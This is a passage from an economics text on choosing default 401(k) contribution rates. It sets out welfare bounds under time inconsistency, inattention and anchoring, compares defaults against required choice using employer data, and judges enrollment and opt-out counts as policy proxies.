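An option here consists of a contribution rate, the cash left over and any effort spent opting out. The default determines which rates take effort to choose, so it changes the options themselves. It may also affect how workers think about their options, in which case it is also part of the frame. An employer could separate these effects by changing the paperwork required for particular rates while keeping the default the same.

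If opting out is only a nuisance, a worker does it when the gain from moving to their ideal rate at least equals the cost. Bernheim and colleagues used this rule to infer the costs from workers' behavior. About 40% of workers acted as if opting out were free. For the rest, the inferred cost averaged more than $3,200 for someone earning $40,000. Few people would give up even $100 to avoid filling in a pension form, so something else must be keeping these workers at the default.

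Time inconsistency may be the explanation. A new contribution rate takes effect later, so the paperwork is the only immediate burden. If a worker choosing on the spot gives future consequences a weight of β, the paperwork seems 1/β times as burdensome as it does in advance. For a $30 task to feel like a $3,000 one, β would have to be 0.01, far below the usual estimates.

Procrastination can produce the same effect with a more ordinary β of 0.75 if workers wrongly expect to change their rate soon. They would have to be almost certain of this, placing a weight of 0.997 on switching after a brief delay. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that workers would remain so confident after a year of failing to switch. The frames in this model differ in when workers decide and in how accurately they predict what they will do later.

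Workers may also ignore their pension unless enough money is at stake. In this model of inattention, frames differ in how much attention they draw to the decision and in which option is the status quo.

Finally, the default may act as an anchor. Someone who would otherwise contribute 3% might choose 5% after seeing a default of 6%. Each possible default is then a separate frame, as each arbitrary number was for the consumer with a budget of 100.

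### Upper and lower bounds in money

Equivalent variation is the amount of money that would be worth as much to a person as a given change. When choices conflict, there may be no single amount, so Bernheim and colleagues use two. EVA is the smallest payment above which the worker would always take the money instead of the change. EVB is the largest payment below which the worker would always take the change. The change is worth at least EVB and at most EVA, and P* doesn't rank the change against payments between them.

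The baseline for each default is a case in which every worker gets their ideal rate without any effort. Most of the figures are negative because they measure losses from that baseline. For example, if a worker loses between $2 and $200, EVA is −$2 and EVB is −$200.

Suppose a firm has three workers who all decide on the spot, when their opt-out costs are 100 times as high as they would be in advance. Ana and Ben would each lose $800 by staying at 0%, and Cara would lose $500 by staying at 6%.

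| Worker | Ideal rate | Cost of opting out (in advance, on the spot) | Loss with a 0% default | Loss with a 6% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6% | $10, $1,000 | $800 | $0 |
| Ben | 6% | $2, $200 | $2 to $200 | $0 |
| Cara | 0% | $2, $200 | $0 | $2 to $200 |
| Total | | | $802 to $1,000 | $2 to $200 |

With a 0% default, Ben opts out. If the firm offered to handle the form for $50 out of his later pay, he would refuse if asked in advance but accept if asked on the spot, so P* does not rank paying the $50 against doing the paperwork himself. P* ranks paying a fee above doing the paperwork if the fee is under $2, and ranks it lower if the fee is over $200.

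Ana stays at 0% because opting out feels like it would cost her $1,000 and would gain her only $800. Her loss is $800 in both frames. The cost of opting out differs by $990 between the frames, but she never incurs that cost, so the difference doesn't widen the gap between her bounds.

Under either default, the totals differ by $198 between frames, but the 6% default is $800 better in both. An analyst who looked only at the width of the bounds could miss that the ranking of the defaults is the same in both frames.

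Adding up dollars also settles conflicts between people by treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, though it doesn't fill the gaps within each person's ranking. Cara is worse off with the 6% default in both frames, so a criterion that required all three workers to agree would not rank the two defaults. Bernheim and colleagues point out that if workers differ enough, every default is undominated by that standard.

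### Results when opting out is costly

The employers' real data show the same pattern as the example. To be conservative, Bernheim and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the inferred opt-out costs were real, or about $25 to $30 for a typical person. Under time inconsistency without procrastination, the gap between the bounds was still generally less than 0.5% of earnings, except at low defaults at the chemical company. Most people who opted out did so because the cost seemed low to them, so welfare evaluations differed little between frames.

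At all three companies, the best default was 6%, the highest contribution the employer would match. Many workers' ideal rate is exactly 6%, because contributing more would earn no extra match. The same default also minimized opt-outs.

| | Chemicals | Insurance | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's match on contributions up to 6% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from a 0% default instead of 6%, judged in advance (% of earnings) | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
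| The same loss, judged on the spot (% of earnings) | 2.29 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Best default without a match, judged in advance | 13% | 0% | 4% |
| Best default without a match, judged on the spot | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| Default that minimizes opt-outs without a match | 15% | 0% | 0% |

For a worker earning $40,000 at the chemical company, the loss from a default contribution rate of zero is about $400 when judged in advance and $900 when judged on the spot. A poor default typically wasted 15 to 30% of the plan's potential benefit to workers.

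Without an employer match, the default that minimized opt-outs was often not the best one. The largest resulting loss was only 0.17% of earnings, at the food company, so Bernheim and colleagues consider minimizing opt-outs a reasonable rule of thumb.

The rule of minimizing opt-outs can fail badly when opt-out costs and ideal rates are related. Suppose six workers want to contribute nothing and can opt out for $5 each, while four want to contribute 6% but face a real cost of $1,000 each to opt out. With a 0% default, nobody opts out, and the four who want 6% lose $800 each, or $3,200 in total. With a 6% default, six workers opt out at a total cost of $30. The rule selects the 0% default because it produces fewer opt-outs, even though its total loss is $3,170 higher.

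Suppose Ana's reluctance comes mostly from inattention, so that she keeps the status quo unless another option is worth at least $990 more. She would then keep whichever of 0% and 6% was the status quo, so P* does not rank the two rates. Her equivalent variation ranges from −$1,790 to $190 with a 0% default, and from −$990 to $990 with a 6% default.

Both bounds rise by $800 when the default moves to 6%. Bernheim and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Counting inattentive choices put one bound about 4.5% of income above the estimate based on attentive choices and the other about 4.5% below it, but both were highest at a 6% default. They conclude that the wide gap matters little for comparing defaults. The agreement between the bounds is weaker than a ranking by P*, though, because Ana's own choices don't favor either rate. If an analyst could show that she had not understood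 her options, and pruned her inattentive choices for that reason, P* would rank the 6% default higher.

The timing of the decision can also change the size of the gap. When Bernheim and colleagues simulated workers who decided in advance whether to opt out, nearly all of them opted out, including those who would later find the task very burdensome. The gap grew to as much as 4% of earnings for workers without mistaken expectations, while procrastinators' losses fell to almost nothing in every frame. Whether the reform creates a conflict or nearly eliminates the losses therefore depends on why workers had kept the default.

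### Results when the default is an anchor

The anchoring model fits the data slightly better and implies much more believable opt-out costs, averaging $54 for someone earning $40,000. Bernheim and colleagues consider anchoring the most plausible explanation, but it makes the defaults much harder to rank.

If opting out is free, each default is the best one when judged in the frame it creates, so P* leaves every default undominated. At the chemical company without a match, raising the default from 0% to 15% lowers welfare by 2.35% of income when judged with the lowest anchor and increases it by 2.89% with the highest.

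The total bounds hide most of this conflict. For the same change, total EVA falls by 0.07% of income and total EVB rises by 0.62%, which can make the default seem unimportant. But each worker's EVA comes from whichever frame gives the highest value, and that frame can change with the default, so comparing total EVA at two defaults can mean comparing judgments made in different frames. An analyst should calculate the effect in each fixed frame before concluding from a flat line that the frames agree.

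One way to reduce the conflict is to judge every default in a frame with no anchor, such as one where employees must pick a rate before starting work. This requires a reason to discard the anchored choices. Evidence that workers mistake the default for useful information might be such a reason.

In the neutral frame, with the employer's match, a 6% default is still slightly better for workers than a default of zero. The difference is 0.39% of earnings at the chemical company, 0.15% at the insurer and 0.22% at the food company. But higher defaults raise contributions, which costs the employer matching payments and the government tax revenue. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that zero is best for society. They didn't measure those costs, and P* as applied to the workers' choices doesn't include them. An employer saves money by following this conclusion, so an employer that cites it should report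 the effect on workers separately.

A more general defense of a zero default is that, under some technical assumptions, it is the only default that leaves no worker worse off than having no plan. With any higher default, someone who wants to contribute nothing has to either contribute or do the paperwork. This is the baseline rule from the reminders example, and it has the same weakness. It protects Cara from a small burden while letting Ana lose $800.

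Goldin and Reck (2022), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, give less weight to anchoring. In a 2020 draft, they note that anchoring fits better partly because it has an extra parameter. They also point out that if opting out is costly, moving the default closer to 10% should reduce the number of people who choose 10%, since some will settle for the nearby default, whereas anchoring should draw more people to rates near the default. Data on pensions, charitable donations, taxi tips and office thermostats fit the opt-out cost prediction.

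### Requiring workers to choose

An employer could also have no default and require each worker to pick a rate. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll et al., 2009) found that this raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points compared with a system where workers were enrolled only if they signed up.

Whether required choice is better than a good default depends on how much of the apparent opt-out cost is real. In their draft, Goldin and Reck estimate that the average apparent cost at the food company is $2,028 for a worker earning $40,000. Required choice is best if less than 8% of that cost, or about $162, is real. Above that threshold, the best policy is the 6% default, which also minimizes opt-outs. Their earlier draft put the threshold at 6 to 9%.

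At $19 an hour, $162 equals more than eight hours of the worker's time. Goldin and Reck think choosing a rate probably takes less than that, which favors required choice. If only 1% of the cost is real, as Bernheim and colleagues assumed, required choice is also the best option.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they compare different options. Bernheim and colleagues concentrated on defaults between zero and the plan's limit. When they also allowed penalties for keeping the default, the best policy was a penalty of about 55% of earnings, large enough to make nearly everyone choose. The result reversed if a small fraction of workers would never choose and would pay the penalty instead. An employer could avoid that problem by requiring a choice without fining anyone. A 6% default may therefore be better than any other default but worse than having no default.

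Required choice carries a larger risk than the 6% default if the 8% estimate is wrong. In Goldin and Reck's calculations, the default loses between 0.4% and 0.5% of earnings, whatever share of the cost is real. Required choice loses nothing if none of the cost is real, but 4.4% if all of it is. If every share is equally likely, the expected losses are 0.4% for the default and 2.3% for required choice.

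The case for required choice also depends on people choosing well when they have to. If workers would still save too little, a default that leads them to save more may be better. Goldin and Reck calculate that average undersaving of about 7% would be enough to rule out required choice, even if opting out had no real cost. Estimates of how many Americans save enough range from less than half to more than 80%, so the research doesn't settle this either.

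Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, assume that one frame reveals what is good for the person, but that the policymaker doesn't know which. A cautious policymaker then prefers policies whose value varies less between the plausible frames. They find that a default set at the rate a person would choose if opting out were free is robust, while an extreme default is not. This result supports the 6% default for the many workers whose ideal rate is 6%. The result is less helpful under anchoring, where Bernheim and colleagues show that the safest default depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

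### When minimizing opt-outs works

In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) explain more generally when an employer should minimize opt-outs. They study what happens as opt-out costs become small, then use simulations to check whether the results are good approximations for larger costs.

Suppose opting out costs $30, but workers may overestimate this cost. Workers keep the default if their loss from doing so is less than the cost they perceive. When the default is near a worker's ideal rate, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the two rates. If ideal rates are spread evenly around the default, the average loss among workers who keep it is one third of the largest loss anyone accepts.

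| Share of the perceived cost that is real | Largest loss a worker accepts | Average loss from keeping the default | Average net gain from keeping the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| One third | $90 | $30 | $0 |
| 10% | $300 | $100 | −$70 |

If more than a third of the perceived cost is real, keeping the default helps workers on average, so the employer should set a default that many will keep. If less than a third is real, the employer should set one that many will reject. When workers differ, the employer should weight each opt-out by η(1 − 1/(3β)), where η is the worker's real cost relative to the average and β is the real share of the perceived cost. Simply counting opt-outs gives the same answer as weighting them if costs and biases are unrelated to workers' ideal rates and to how quickly their losses grow. In the earlier example with ten workers, costs and ideal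 rates were related, so the simple count gave the wrong answer.

The threshold of one third is much higher than Goldin and Reck's 8%. The employer's match probably explains much of the difference. Workers whose ideal rate is exactly 6% lose nothing by keeping a 6% default, however much they exaggerate the cost of leaving it. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that when many workers share an ideal rate like this one and costs are small, the weight becomes η, which is always positive. But the apparent costs at the food company are large, so a 6% default also keeps people who want very different rates. That leaves some room for required choice to do better.

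### Effects after the first year

Most workers in the data that Bernheim and colleagues used had been eligible for between several months and a little over a year. Differences between policies may be smaller later. Carroll, Choi and colleagues found that required choice produced in three months a pattern of saving that would take thirty months to develop if workers had to sign up. Comparing enrollment rates soon after hiring can therefore overstate the lasting difference between two policies. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell also cite 2023 research by Taha Choukhmane suggesting that defaults may affect many workers only temporarily.

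A temporary effect can still be expensive. With a 50% match on contributions up to 6% of pay, a worker earning $40,000 who contributes nothing misses $1,200 a year in matching payments. Over thirty months, the worker misses $3,000 and does not get it back by joining later. Most of the losses would fall on the people who take longest to adjust.

An employer should therefore track total contributions and missed matching payments for several years, including for workers who leave. A high enrollment rate in the third month provides little evidence about either.

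### Verdict on the two proxies

The share of workers enrolled fails the reversal test if the criterion is the dollar total. Anyone who wants to contribute something will be enrolled whether the default is 1% or 6%. People who want to contribute nothing are less likely to opt out if the default is 1%. A 1% default should therefore enroll at least as many people as a 6% default, but the 6% default is better in dollars in both frames of the time-inconsistency model. An employer that maximized enrollment could easily end up with a low default that leaves much of the match unclaimed.

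The number of opt-outs is a better metric. With an employer match, it identifies the best default at all three companies, and without one, the losses are small. But these results support using it only to choose among defaults when the opt-out procedure stays the same. They don't show whether the employer should have a default at all.

Both proxies fail if the employer can change the procedure. Suppose it automatically enrolls workers at 6% and then requires a notarized form to opt out. Enrollment rises and opt-outs fall, but under time inconsistency, no worker gains in either frame, and everyone who would have opted out is worse off. This result doesn't depend on adding up dollars across workers. To defend the form, the employer would need evidence that the workers who wanted to opt out were making a mistake.

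Under anchoring, the criterion leaves the defaults unranked, so neither proxy can identify a best one. The employer should report that it is choosing on the workers' behalf and disclose how much it would pay in matching contributions under each default. At the chemical company, the match for a worker who earns $40,000 and contributes 6% is $2,400 a year.

Better data could narrow the gap. The employer could randomly assign some new hires to choose a rate weeks before the form is due. Under both models of time inconsistency, more of them would opt out. Among workers who decide on the spot, clearly explaining the likely result of delay should increase opt-outs by procrastinators, but not by people who already expect to keep the default. To test for anchoring, the employer could show different example rates while keeping the default and the paperwork the same.

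Evidence on attention is mixed. Bernheim and colleagues cite a survey that drew unenrolled workers' attention to their 401(k) without raising enrollment. They also cite a study in which reminders did affect saving. Testing whether workers understand the match and the default would help an analyst decide which choices to prune.

The employer could find out how much of the opt-out cost is real by timing people as they choose a rate and asking what they would pay to avoid a similar form. At the food company, the result would matter most if it were near $162.
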